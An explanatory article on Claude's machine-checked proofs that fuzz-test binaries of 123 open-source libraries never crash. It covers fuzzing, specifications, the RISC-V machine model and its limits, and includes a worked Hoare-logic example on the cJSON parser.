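# Claude's formal proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries

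## Testing, proof and what was reported in October 2026

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input and every run that the statement covers. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, but for most of that time few people used it, because a proof usually cost many times more than the program itself. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, the result of a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem. The paper reported that the language model Claude had written such proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs build on and that anyone may read and reuse. The proofs covered a modest property, that the code ends normally and does not crash. Software developers had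 until then relied on testing for this kind of assurance, and the proofs start from existing tests.

### Fuzzing

Many of the older open-source libraries are written in C or C++, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. These memory errors may crash the program or go unnoticed, and in bad cases they let an attacker take control of the machine with a carefully built file or message. The usual way to look for them is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* describes fuzzing as the method developers most commonly use to look for vulnerabilities before release.

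To fuzz a library, a developer first writes an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to chosen functions of the library. The developer then compiles it with AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that crash the program when it makes certain memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, flips bits in them, cuts them up and splices them together, and runs the entry point on each result, often thousands of times a second. Most fuzzers also record which branches of the code each input reached, and keep the inputs that reached new ones to modify further. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that the developers can reproduce the bug.

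Google has continuously fuzzed open-source projects since 2016, free of charge, through a service named OSS-Fuzz. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit) and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. It now covers more than 1,300 projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that its false-alarm rate is near zero, as one would expect, because every report includes an input that crashes the program.

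A crash is conclusive evidence of a bug, but a year without one is evidence only about the inputs that the fuzzer ran, which are a tiny fraction of those possible. There are more than 10<sup>240</sup> different inputs of just 100 bytes, and a fuzzer that ran a million every second would get through about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> in a year. Using code coverage to guide the fuzzer helps a great deal, but it cannot help with code that no entry point calls, and it helps little where a branch misbehaves only for one rare combination of values. In GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a security researcher who audited popular projects concludes that even those with years of OSS-Fuzz testing can contain serious vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, the encryption library on which most secure websites rely, had one for two decades. Google's researchers found it in 2024, after they had a language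 model write additional entry points.

### Statements about every input

A tiny example shows how a proof differs from a test. Take a function abs, meant to return the absolute value of a 32-bit integer, that is, of a whole number between −2<sup>31</sup> and 2<sup>31</sup> − 1. It returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. A test checks one case:

abs(−5) = 5

A statement about all inputs looks like this:

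for every 32-bit integer x, abs(x) ≥ 0

The test passes, and the statement is false. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so the negation of −2,147,483,648 does not fit, and on common processors the result of negating that number is the same negative number again. One input in 4,294,967,296 breaks the function, and a tester who draws inputs at random will probably not draw it. Anyone who tries to prove the statement runs straight into it. The case x ≥ 0 is trivial. The case x < 0 requires that −x be at most 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, and this fails at x = −2<sup>31</sup> and nowhere else. Once the statement carries the extra condition x > −2<sup>31</sup>, both cases go through, and two lines of argument settle more than four billion inputs. (A computer could also try all four billion one by one. For inputs of 100 bytes it could not, while the argument by cases need not grow with the number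 of inputs.)

A specification is the precise statement to be proved, and the abs example shows most of what makes specifications difficult. Adding the condition made the statement true but did not fix the function, so callers must now make sure they never pass it the forbidden value. The statement is also weak, since a function that returns 0 for every x satisfies it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) says that a proof rules out every bug or attack that would violate the specified properties, but no others. That abs returns the right number is a stronger property, an example of functional correctness. Claude proved crash freedom, which is a weaker kind of property.

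A proof about a real program has thousands of cases, too many for anyone to check reliably on paper. People therefore use proof assistants, software in which they write definitions, specifications and proofs. A small core program, the checker, accepts or rejects each step. The most important proof assistants in this field are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them too. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a Rocq proof, about 60,000 lines long, of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The first proof, by Appel and Haken in 1976, had relied on computer calculation. To prove something about a program, one must also give the proof assistant a mathematical description of what the program does when it runs. The checker cannot compare that description with the real machine. The description, the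 specification and the checker make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean.

### Why proof stayed rare

The standard example of how much work a proof can take is seL4, a microkernel, which is the minimal core of an operating system. Writing it took about 2 person-years. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and some 200,000 lines of Isabelle. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this was 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of the program, as of 2009. The other famous case is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that it translates programs correctly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proofs are eight times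 as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Dafny is a programming language that attempts to reduce the work of proving programs correct. Its verifier hands much of the reasoning to automatic solvers for logical formulas. When a solver can't complete a proof, the programmer must supply hints, such as an invariant, which is a statement that holds every time execution reaches a given point, such as the start of a loop. Finding the right invariant takes a knowledge of logic that most developers never acquired. Proof assistants require even more expertise, because the user writes far more of the argument. Kleppmann estimates that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, though he calls this a wild guess.

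Kleppmann argues that proof is rare because, for most systems, it costs more than the bugs it would remove. Part of the reason may be that users suffer from the bugs while the developer pays for the proof, but he thinks verification would have been too expensive for most developers even if they had borne all the damage themselves. On his account, proof could become worthwhile if proofs became cheaper or bugs became more expensive.

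Kleppmann's essay, dated 8 December 2025, forecast the first of these. He wrote that language models were becoming good at writing proof scripts but still needed a specialist to guide them, and he expected full automation within a few years. Galois, a company with long experience in formal methods, had tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on proofs of this kind. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how the agent surprised the expert using it by completing many complex steps independently, but still needed the expert to act as project manager. Kleppmann also expected demand for proofs to grow, because if AI writes the code, he would rather have a proof that it is correct than ask people to review it.

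Kleppmann argues that proof is one of the best applications of language models, even though they often produce confident nonsense. The model proposes a proof, the checker rejects it at the first step that does not follow, and the model uses the error message to try again. Failed attempts waste computing time but do no other harm, and nobody has to trust the model or even read the proof. The argument depends on the model being unable to change the specification or add assumptions, and the checker will still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Kleppmann concedes this. He expected the difficulty to move to the specification, which he regarded as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

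By autumn 2026, people in the field thought much of this had come true. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, noted a large spike in web searches for formal methods and named AI coding as the main cause. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers it hard to deny that AI has made verification mainstream, and points to the number of new companies. Both the searches and the companies measure interest more than use. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the company Runtime Verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now choosing what to prove and how to model the program. Kleppmann had predicted this shift. Keles is optimistic, but hearing that a system is "formally verified" gives him little confidence, because people mean so many different things by it.

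### The October 2026 result

Anthropic published the result on 22 October 2026. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI systems can do in areas such as cyberattack, did the work with Theorem. They turned fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz into specifications. Claude then proved crash freedom for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, using the libraries' compiled machine code for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that the theorems cover every input under 64 MB within a modelled computing environment, that Rocq's checker accepted the proofs, and that the project took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), give the length of the proofs as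 about 180 million lines of Rocq, while Keles, linking to the same post, mentions a billion.

Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because seL4's developers proved functional correctness and Claude proved only that nothing crashes. Length is also a poor measure of achievement when a model writes the proof. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary (a compiled program file) of 18,000 instructions, which is three times the length of the seL4 proof for a weaker property. It is more remarkable that Claude's work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

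### Why a team that studies attacks wanted proofs

Kleppmann's other condition, costlier bugs, had also changed. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The same team had used Claude for six months to scan important open-source projects and had collected over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had managed to review about 6,000. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single $1.2 million run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which would let an ordinary user gain greater powers over the machine. That is about $1,300 per flaw, and an attacker with a comparable model could find flaws at the same price.

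Repairs have not kept pace with findings. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger in November 2026, and its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked "fixed". Nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes had been added since September. Dividing 217 by 37,966 exaggerates the problem, because many of the findings were candidates that no person had yet reviewed. Even so, VulnCheck concludes that the findings overwhelm the projects' maintainers, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, contrasts the 217 fixes with thousands of reported flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own figures and accepts only part of the criticism, noting that the ledger omits flaws that companies such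 as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The backlog has led to few known attacks so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and identified two that attackers had exploited.

Repairs can be automated too. OpenAI's run generated patches as well as finding flaws, and since July 2026 OSS-Fuzz has attached patches by CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, to eligible reports. But Google's engineers still review every patch before it goes out, as Kilian and Ingram explain, and maintainers must then decide whether to accept it. A patch also gives no information about the next flaw, which a stronger model may find a few months later. Anthropic argues that the standard defences no longer suffice when AI can find and exploit bugs easily, and that developers therefore need proof that a whole class of bugs is absent.

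Some of the libraries crashed, and no one can prove crash freedom for code that crashes. Claude patched the bugs found during the work, so for the affected entry points the theorem applies to the patched code. Users benefit only when the library's maintainers adopt the patch.

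## The cJSON parser: what the theorem says

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. For example, {"name": "Ada", "born": 1815} is a JSON object with two members. cJSON is a small C library that reads JSON, builds a tree of linked records from it in memory, and can write the tree back out as text. Parsers are a natural target for attackers because their input often comes from strangers over a network. cJSON's fuzz test is very short, so it is a convenient example of how a test becomes a theorem.

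### The test program

The test is a C function that receives a string of bytes and its length. As Debian's *cjson_read_fuzzer.c* shows, it returns at once unless the input meets three conditions. The input must be longer than four bytes, its last byte must be zero, because C programs mark the end of a text with a zero byte, and each of its first four bytes must be the character 0 or the character 1. Those four characters determine whether the test will also strip the text of white space, whether the parser must reject anything that follows the JSON value, whether the output has line breaks and indentation, and which of the library's printing functions the test calls. Everything from the fifth byte onwards goes to cJSON_ParseWithOpts, the parser.

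Given the input 0110[1,2] followed by a zero byte, the parser builds an array of two numbers, and the test prints it with indentation and then releases the memory. If the closing bracket were missing, the parser would report failure and the test would return without printing. Both outcomes are fine, since a parser should reject malformed text.

The test never looks at the printed text. It contains no expected result and no comparison, so it can fail only if something crashes.

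### What AddressSanitizer adds

If the parser read one byte past the end of a block of memory it had allocated, the program would probably still end normally, because that byte almost always belongs to the same program. So a theorem that the ordinary program always ends normally could be true even if the parser had many memory errors.

AddressSanitizer closes most of this gap. It surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone, keeps a map of the bytes the program may currently use, and adds instructions that check the map before a read or write. If the access touches a forbidden byte, these instructions stop the program. Released blocks stay forbidden for a while, so the checks also catch code that keeps using them. If a test compiled this way ends normally, then no such error happened. Similarly, an assertion is a line in which the programmer states a condition that should hold at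 that point, and the program stops if it doesn't. The property can therefore include all the failures that EconoTimes lists (crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions), even though the statement concerns only how the program ends.

AddressSanitizer can miss an access that jumps over the forbidden zone and lands in another block in use, an overflow from one field of a record into the next, or a read of memory that the program owns but has not yet written to. Jumping over the zone is a smaller problem for a proof than for a test. If the input controls how far an access strays, some input will usually make it land in the forbidden zone, and a theorem about every input rules that out. A read that always lands exactly 4,000 bytes too far could still go undetected.

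### From one input to every input

Call the compiled test P. A fuzzer runs P on one input at a time. The theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, every run of P ends normally. In simplified notation:

∀x ( |x| < 2<sup>26</sup> → ∀r ( r ∈ Runs(P, x) → Normal(r) ) )

The sign ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "if … then".

Here x is a string of bytes, |x| is its length, and 2<sup>26</sup> bytes are 64 MB, counting a megabyte as 2<sup>20</sup> bytes. The number of strings the theorem covers has more than 160 million digits. Only about one random string in 69 billion gets past the filters at the start of the test, and P returns immediately on all the others. Together, the strings that get past contain every possible text, well-formed or not, under each of the 16 settings of the four switches.

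Runs(P, x) is the set of all runs of P on x that the machine model allows. The model covers what each processor instruction does and how the operating system treats the running program. One input can lead to several runs because the operating system makes choices the program cannot predict, such as the address where it places the program's memory or how many bytes it delivers when the program reads its input. Because of the second "for every", the proof must cover every choice the model leaves open.

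Normal(r) means that in run r the program exits on its own, without the operating system, AddressSanitizer or a failed assertion stopping it. Read literally, this also rules out inputs on which the parser loops forever. But it sets no time limit, so a run of any finite length can satisfy it. Fuzzers usually report inputs that take too long, so the old test is stricter than the theorem in this respect.

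The formula shows only one assumption, the limit on length. The others are in the definition of Runs. If the model described an instruction wrongly, the formula could hold for the model but not for the machine. If the model allowed no run for some input, the formula would automatically be true for that input, so a run that gets stuck must count as a failure. A mistake recently turned up in one widely used model, Sail's formal description of RISC-V, when a group relied on it to prove an operating system kernel correct.

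### One statement for 239 tests

Only P changes in the statement for any other library. This saves much of the work of writing specifications, which Kleppmann expected to become the main difficulty. Someone writing them by hand for all 123 libraries would have to learn what each library's functions do and what callers may pass to them.

The fuzz tests already did part of this work. For instance, cJSON_ParseWithOpts searches for the zero byte at the end of the text, and if the caller has left it out, the search continues past the end of the text. That is the caller's mistake, not a bug in cJSON. The filter on the last byte keeps such calls out of the test, and so out of the theorem, just as the condition x > −2<sup>31</sup> excluded the forbidden input to abs. People who want to know what Claude proved can read the general statement once and then one short test for each entry point. *Announcing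 Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) makes a similar argument for a project on another processor, where the execution model takes effort only once and the statements about particular programs are much smaller than the proofs. Also, most of the cJSON tests existed before anyone planned to prove anything about them, so the people who wrote them had no reason to make them easy to prove.

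However, the theorem can be no better than the test. If a test mistakenly filtered out every input, P would always return immediately, and the theorem would be true and easy to prove but worthless. A developer who fuzzed the same test would notice that it reached almost none of the library's code, but a proof checker would accept the proof without warning.

Even a good fuzz test leaves a lot unchecked, most obviously whether the parser's output is correct. If cJSON read every number as 7, the theorem about its test would still hold. Some JSON libraries have more demanding tests. The test for JSON for Modern C++ parses the input, writes the result as text, parses that text and writes it again, then asserts that the two texts are equal. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a test that writes a parsed value out, reads it back and checks that the value is unchanged. A proof that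 either test never crashes would also show that its comparison always succeeds, because a failed check stops the program. It still wouldn't show that the library parses correctly, since a library that read every text as null, and wrote null as "null", would pass both tests.

Logic bugs are errors in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools can detect. Crash-freedom theorems made from fuzz tests cover the same failures, so they also miss most logic bugs. The team that produced the proofs published this paper six weeks later, after trying four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The simplest methods worked best.

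The theorem does not cover secrecy either. Suppose a function compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first wrong character. It takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right, so an attacker who measures the time can guess the password piece by piece without causing a crash. A library might also copy a record into its output before filling in all its fields, and so send out whatever an earlier user's request had left in that memory. AddressSanitizer does not report this, because the program is allowed to use the memory.

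Finally, the theorem doesn't cover functions that the test never calls, including cJSON's functions for building, copying, comparing and editing JSON trees. Even the functions the test does call, it calls in only a few ways. For example, a copy of the test in the code of openvela, an operating system for small devices, shows that the test always asks for an initial buffer of one byte when it prints through cJSON_PrintBuffered. That size suits a test because the buffer must grow almost at once, but an application may ask for any size, and the theorem doesn't rule out bugs that need a different one. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of talking about verified software. For cJSON, that property would be crash freedom of one test program.

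### Why the proof is about the binary

The theorem is about cJSON's compiled binary, so it covers the instructions the compiler actually produced, even if the compiler made a mistake. A proof about the C source would carry over to the binary only if the compiler translated the source correctly, and Keles points out that compilers have many bugs. Developers could avoid this problem by using CompCert, a compiler whose translation has been proved correct, but the developers of most libraries use other compilers.

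Keles's other reason is that each programming language needs its own mathematical model, while all compiled programs for one processor share the same model. The processor model is presumably also simpler. The C standard leaves the result of many operations undefined, including the negation of −2<sup>31</sup> in the abs example, and a model of C has to handle each of these cases. The corresponding processor instruction always has a definite result. Leip adds that some libraries contain machine code written by hand for speed, which has no source in a higher-level language to prove anything about.

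Programs also depend on code written by other people. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing an implementation of the compression format zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof covered the program as written in Lean but not the runtime. The binaries that Claude worked on include the supporting code from the C library, so an overflow there would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

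Proving theorems about a binary takes more labour than proving them about its source. The named variables and visible loops of a C program become numbered registers, addresses and jumps in the binary. Leip concedes that working on binaries makes each proof larger, and the example that OpenNET gives comes to about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Until recently that would have been a strong argument for staying with the source, but it is weaker now that a model writes the proofs.

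The argument from compiler bugs is weaker than it looks, however, because hardly anyone will run the binary that the theorem describes. It contains a fuzz test and AddressSanitizer's checks, which slow a program down considerably, and an application that uses cJSON contains neither. The application's developers compile the library again, perhaps with another compiler, and get different instructions. To apply the result to their copy, they must trust that both compilers translated the same source faithfully. They must also trust that the compiler put AddressSanitizer's checks in all the right places, because a missing check would make the theorem easier to prove and less informative. Users must therefore still trust compilers, and they will get the full benefit of this approach only when someone proves the theorem about the file they run.

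### The modelled machine

The machine in the model has a RISC-V processor and runs Linux. P runs on it as one single-threaded process with a fixed amount of memory. The binary is static, meaning it contains all the library code it needs. It uses musl as its C library, which provides the basic routines that nearly every C program uses. Each of these assumptions leaves some possible failures that the theorem does not rule out.

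Some bugs appear on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, but not on RISC-V. Dividing an integer by zero produces −1 on RISC-V and the program continues, but on x86 the program crashes. If a library divided by a number taken from the input, an attacker could crash the x86 version by sending a zero, while the RISC-V version might well satisfy the theorem. The C type char also behaves differently. With the usual compilers, it holds values from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86, so the byte 200 becomes −56 on x86. A function that uses that value as an index into a 256-entry table works on RISC-V, but on x86 it reads memory before the start of the table. A fuzzer running on x86 can find both bugs, so it is worth continuing to fuzz after the proof.

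Processors and memory chips may also depart from their specifications. OpenNET lists anomalous hardware behaviour among the risks the proofs do not cover. For example, a single flipped bit in a pointer can make correct code write to the wrong address.

The model represents Linux as a set of assumptions about how it responds to the program's requests. Real systems can do things that such a model leaves out. For example, if a program treats a file as part of its memory and another program shortens the file, Linux kills the first program when it touches the missing part. Leip's project has to make such assumptions explicitly, for instance that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. openvela is not based on Linux, so its responses need not match the model at all.

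The theorem covers only a single thread, but server programs usually have many threads that share memory. One thread may delete a JSON tree while another is still printing it, and the second thread then reads memory that the program has already released. Whether this happens may depend on a timing difference of a few nanoseconds. cJSON is in general not safe to use from several threads without precautions, and the theorem doesn't establish which precautions are enough.

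Most installed programs are dynamically linked. The program's file names the libraries it needs but doesn't contain their code, which Linux loads when the program starts. A system update can replace a library with a faulty version without changing the program. If an attacker can put a file in a folder that the system searches first, the program will load the attacker's code. Static linking rules out both problems, which makes the theorem easier to state but less representative of how programs ordinarily run.

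On most Linux systems the C library is glibc, which is larger and more complicated than musl. When a program starts, glibc checks the processor and selects the fastest available version of many routines, often one that programmers wrote directly in machine instructions. Leip compares the two libraries' versions of strcmp, which checks whether two texts are equal. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, 4 of which are branches. The version that glibc selected on Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. A mistake in that code could crash a program that uses cJSON without making the theorem false.

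The limits on memory and input are related, because a larger input can make a library request more memory. On a 64-bit processor, cJSON uses a 64-byte record for every item, so an input of just under 64 MB that consists of one long array of zeros makes it request about 2 GB. If there isn't enough memory, a library that checks for failed requests can stop cleanly, but one that continues as if it had the memory will crash. If the model had plenty of memory, the request might never fail, and a library without these checks might satisfy the theorem but still crash on a small device. The input limit can also hide bugs. Many programs store lengths as 32-bit integers, which overflow at 2<sup>31</sup>, or about 2.1 billion. A program that counts the bytes of its input this way goes wrong only when the file is larger than 2 GB.

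Together, the assumptions describe a machine that few people use. Anthropic concedes, in a remark that Leip quotes, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM (the processor family in nearly all phones) and link them dynamically against glibc. For these users the theorem is strong evidence but not a proof. If cJSON lacked a necessary length check, it would lack it on every processor, and the RISC-V proof attempt would most likely have failed. The theorem is much weaker evidence about failures caused by the processor, the C library or the way the program is linked.

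Anthropic replies that such limits can be overcome, and two later results give this some support. Eight days after Anthropic's publication, Leip announced a proof about an x86 program that contains glibc, and on 10 November Chaudhuri and colleagues published proofs about ARM machine code from the messaging service Signal. Extending the proofs to other processors and C libraries therefore seems to require only more work. Threads and dynamic linking may be harder, and Leip's model, like Anthropic's, still covers only statically linked, single-threaded programs.

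## The cJSON parser: how the proof works

The cJSON test has too many possible runs to check one at a time, so the proof describes what is true of every run whenever it reaches a given instruction. It then shows that no instruction can lead from such a state to a crash. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this method in the late 1960s for flowcharts and higher-level languages. It also works for machine instructions, though the descriptions are longer.

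### States and steps

The state of a running program is everything that determines what it can do next. On RISC-V this means the registers, the memory and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. A 64-bit RISC-V processor has 31 general registers that can change, each holding 64 bits, so these registers alone can be filled in about 10<sup>597</sup> ways. The model of Linux adds other information to the state, such as which addresses the program may use and how much of its input it has read.

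Each instruction turns one state into another. For example, `addi a0, a0, 1` adds 1 to the register `a0`, moves the program counter to the following instruction and changes nothing else. If `a0` already holds the largest 64-bit number, the result is 0. A request to Linux can lead to any of several states, because Linux may deliver 10 bytes of the input or 4,000. Some states have no next state, and these count as crashes. For example, the program counter may point at bytes that are not an instruction, or the next instruction may read an address that does not belong to the program.

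Suppose a set of states contains every state in which Linux can start the program, contains no crashed state, and is closed, meaning that every step from a state in the set leads to a state in the set. Then no run can crash, however long it lasts. Showing that the set is closed requires an argument for each instruction, not for each run. The hard part is describing the set. It must include every state that some input can bring about, but if the description is too broad, it will also include states from which the next step crashes.

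### Preconditions and postconditions

Nobody could write down such a set for a whole binary in one go, so people divide the program into pieces. In Hoare's notation, {A} C {B} means that if the precondition A holds when execution reaches the code C, then C runs without crashing, and the postcondition B holds if C finishes. For two RISC-V instructions this looks as follows:

{a0 = v, and v < 2<sup>64</sup> − 1} addi a0, a0, 1 {a0 = v + 1}

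{a0 = v, and the program may read address v} lbu a2, 0(a0) {a0 = v, and a2 = the byte at address v}

The instruction lbu loads one byte into a2 from the address in a0. The program crashes if it isn't allowed to read that address, so using the rule for lbu requires first proving that it is. Proofs about consecutive pieces of code can be combined. If {A} C {B} and {B} D {E} hold, then so does {A} C D {E}. At a branch, the proof splits into two cases, one assuming that the condition is true and the other that it is false.

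A proof must also keep track of what has not changed. After the program writes to one block of memory, what the proof established about other blocks remains true only if they don't overlap with the first. Proving this separately for every write and block would be tedious. Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's method, avoids most of this work. The description of a piece of code mentions only the registers and memory that the code uses, and a general rule guarantees that everything else stays the same.

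Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used this approach for xv6, a small operating system kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. (Their project exposed the mistake in Sail's model of RISC-V, and Zeldovich is also an author of Anthropic's paper.) They proved a specification for every instruction, then used those to prove a specification for every function in the kernel. They also proved that anything proved in the logic holds for every execution of the machine model. Rocq checks this theorem too, so readers need not trust the logic.

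Another approach is to translate the binary first. An existing tool translates the machine code into an intermediate language, and IsaBIL, a framework that Griffin, Dongol and Raad built in Isabelle, applies Hoare logic to the result. The same rules then work for x86 and RISC-V, but users presumably have to trust the translation.

### A loop of five instructions

Straight-line code is easy to handle because one can apply the rules one after another. Loops are harder because the number of passes depends on the input. The loop below scans a buffer for a zero byte. Register a0 holds the address of the next byte, and a1 holds the address just past the end of the buffer.

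| Label | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| loop | beq a0, a1, done | If a0 equals a1, go to done |
| | lbu a2, 0(a0) | Load the byte at address a0 into a2 |
| | beq a2, zero, done | If that byte is zero, go to done |
| | addi a0, a0, 1 | Add 1 to a0 |
| | j loop | Go back to loop |

Let the buffer start at address s and have n bytes, all of which the program may read. The precondition is that a0 = s and a1 = s + n, and that s + n fits in 64 bits. The invariant at the label loop is this:

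there is a whole number k such that 0 ≤ k ≤ n, a0 = s + k and a1 = s + n

Here k is the number of bytes the loop has passed. The invariant holds when execution first reaches the loop, with k = 0, because a0 = s.

Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a pass. If a0 = a1, the program leaves the loop. If not, then k ≠ n, and since k ≤ n, we have k < n. The program loads the byte at s + k and leaves the loop if the byte is zero. Otherwise it sets a0 to s + k + 1. This is at most s + n, so it fits in 64 bits and cannot wrap round to 0. The invariant therefore holds at the start of the next pass, with k + 1 in place of k.

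The last step is to rule out an out-of-bounds read. Only the load accesses memory, and the program reaches it only when k < n. The address s + k is therefore inside the buffer, as the precondition of lbu requires.

The argument is the same for a buffer of 10 bytes and one of 60 million, so a proof of this kind doesn't get longer as the inputs do. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026), a critical study of Anthropic's method, describes the 64 MB limit as a parameter that one can raise by regenerating the specification and repeating the proof.

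These three checks don't show that the loop ends, since a loop that only jumped back to its own start would pass them all. The theorem about cJSON requires the program to end, so the proof also needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. In the example this is n − k, the number of bytes left. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need such an argument, since an operating system is not supposed to end. Their theorem restricts what xv6 may output but would also hold if xv6 never output anything. They point out that running the system is enough to rule this out.

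If the load came before the comparison with a1, the proof would fail. With no zero byte in the buffer, k would reach n and the program would read the byte just past the end, so the precondition of lbu could not be proved. Changing the invariant to k < n would not help, because the last pass raises k to n. No other invariant would work either, because the program would still read past the end.

An invariant only needs to be strong enough to prove the desired property. Proving that the loop finds the first zero byte would require adding to the invariant that none of the first k bytes is zero. This addition is unnecessary for proving crash freedom, unless later code relies on it.

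In the real binary, AddressSanitizer's check runs before the load. It looks up the entry for a0 in the map, which normally has one byte for every eight bytes of memory, and jumps to an error routine if the entry shows that the access is invalid. The proof must show that this jump never happens. The invariant must therefore also state that the map marks all n bytes as usable, and the proof must show that the map stays correct whenever the program allocates or frees memory.

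According to Lim and colleagues, the binaries also contain checks from UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which stop the program at operations that the C standard leaves undefined. In the usual configuration, the checks cover integer division by zero, so the theorem can rule out this bug even though a RISC-V processor would keep running after it.

cJSON has a similar loop. When the parser meets a quotation mark, it scans ahead for the closing one and makes sure at every step that it hasn't reached the end of the input. A backslash makes it skip the next character as well, so k can grow by 2 in a single pass, and the code has to check that there is a second byte to skip.

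After that, the parser allocates a block for the decoded text, and another loop copies the characters into it. This loop needs a less obvious invariant, because it reads from one place and writes to another. cJSON calculates the size of the block by counting the bytes of the string and subtracting one for every escape sequence (a backslash and what follows it). The loop stays within the block if the number of bytes written never exceeds the number of bytes read minus the number of escape sequences passed. For \n, which stands for a line break, the loop reads two bytes and writes one, so it uses exactly the space set aside. For \u20ac, the euro sign, it reads six bytes and writes three, leaving two to spare. An invariant that said only that both positions were within bounds at the start of a pass would not be enough to prove that the next byte fits.

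### Functions

The cJSON test calls the memory allocator from many places, and proving the allocator correct again for each call would be impractical. Claude therefore gives each function a precondition and a postcondition, proves once that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does, and uses that result at every call. For malloc, the function that allocates memory, the precondition is that the allocator's internal lists are in order. The postcondition is that they are still in order and that malloc has returned either zero, meaning failure, or the address of a new block of the requested size that overlaps no block in use. The lists must be in order before and after every allocator function runs.

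In a binary, even returning from a function requires proof. A RISC-V function returns by jumping to the address in the register ra. If it calls other functions first, it has to save this address on the stack, and the proof must show that nothing overwrites it there. Attackers have traditionally taken over programs by overwriting this address, so the extra work has a practical benefit. cJSON also calls malloc through a variable that contains malloc's address, which lets applications supply their own allocator. The proof therefore needs an invariant that the variable still contains the right address. Recursive functions, such as those cJSON uses to parse nested arrays, also require a limit on how deep the calls can go.

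A precondition has to hold only for the calls the program actually makes. This makes the proof easier, but Lim and colleagues consider it the method's main weakness. They illustrate it with an invented library that reads data in portions. Its read function remembers its position in the data and should never copy more bytes than are left, but it mistakenly limits each portion to the total size of the data.

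The library's fuzz test reads only once, from position 0, where the number of bytes left equals the total size, so a proof with the precondition "the position is 0" succeeds. But an application that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data will read 16 bytes past the end. Proving the function safe for all callers would require the invariant that the position never exceeds the size, and the faulty function violates it because the second read moves the position to 80.

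Lim and colleagues believe that the existing proofs succeeded largely because each fuzz test makes one fixed sequence of calls and starts with a freshly initialised library. For 29 of the libraries, they had language models write new tests that can make calls in any permitted order. The old cJSON test calls 6.5% of the library's public functions, and the new one calls all of them. They published the new tests as challenges, without proofs, so nobody knows yet whether Claude could find the stronger invariants these proofs would need. The example is invented, but fuzzing with the new tests did find new bugs.

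The objection applies less to cJSON's internal functions. The fuzz test can give the parser any text, so the functions for strings, numbers and arrays must work at any position in the input and any permitted depth of nesting. Claude had to find general invariants for these functions. The assumption that the library has just started helps mainly with data that persists from one public call to the next.

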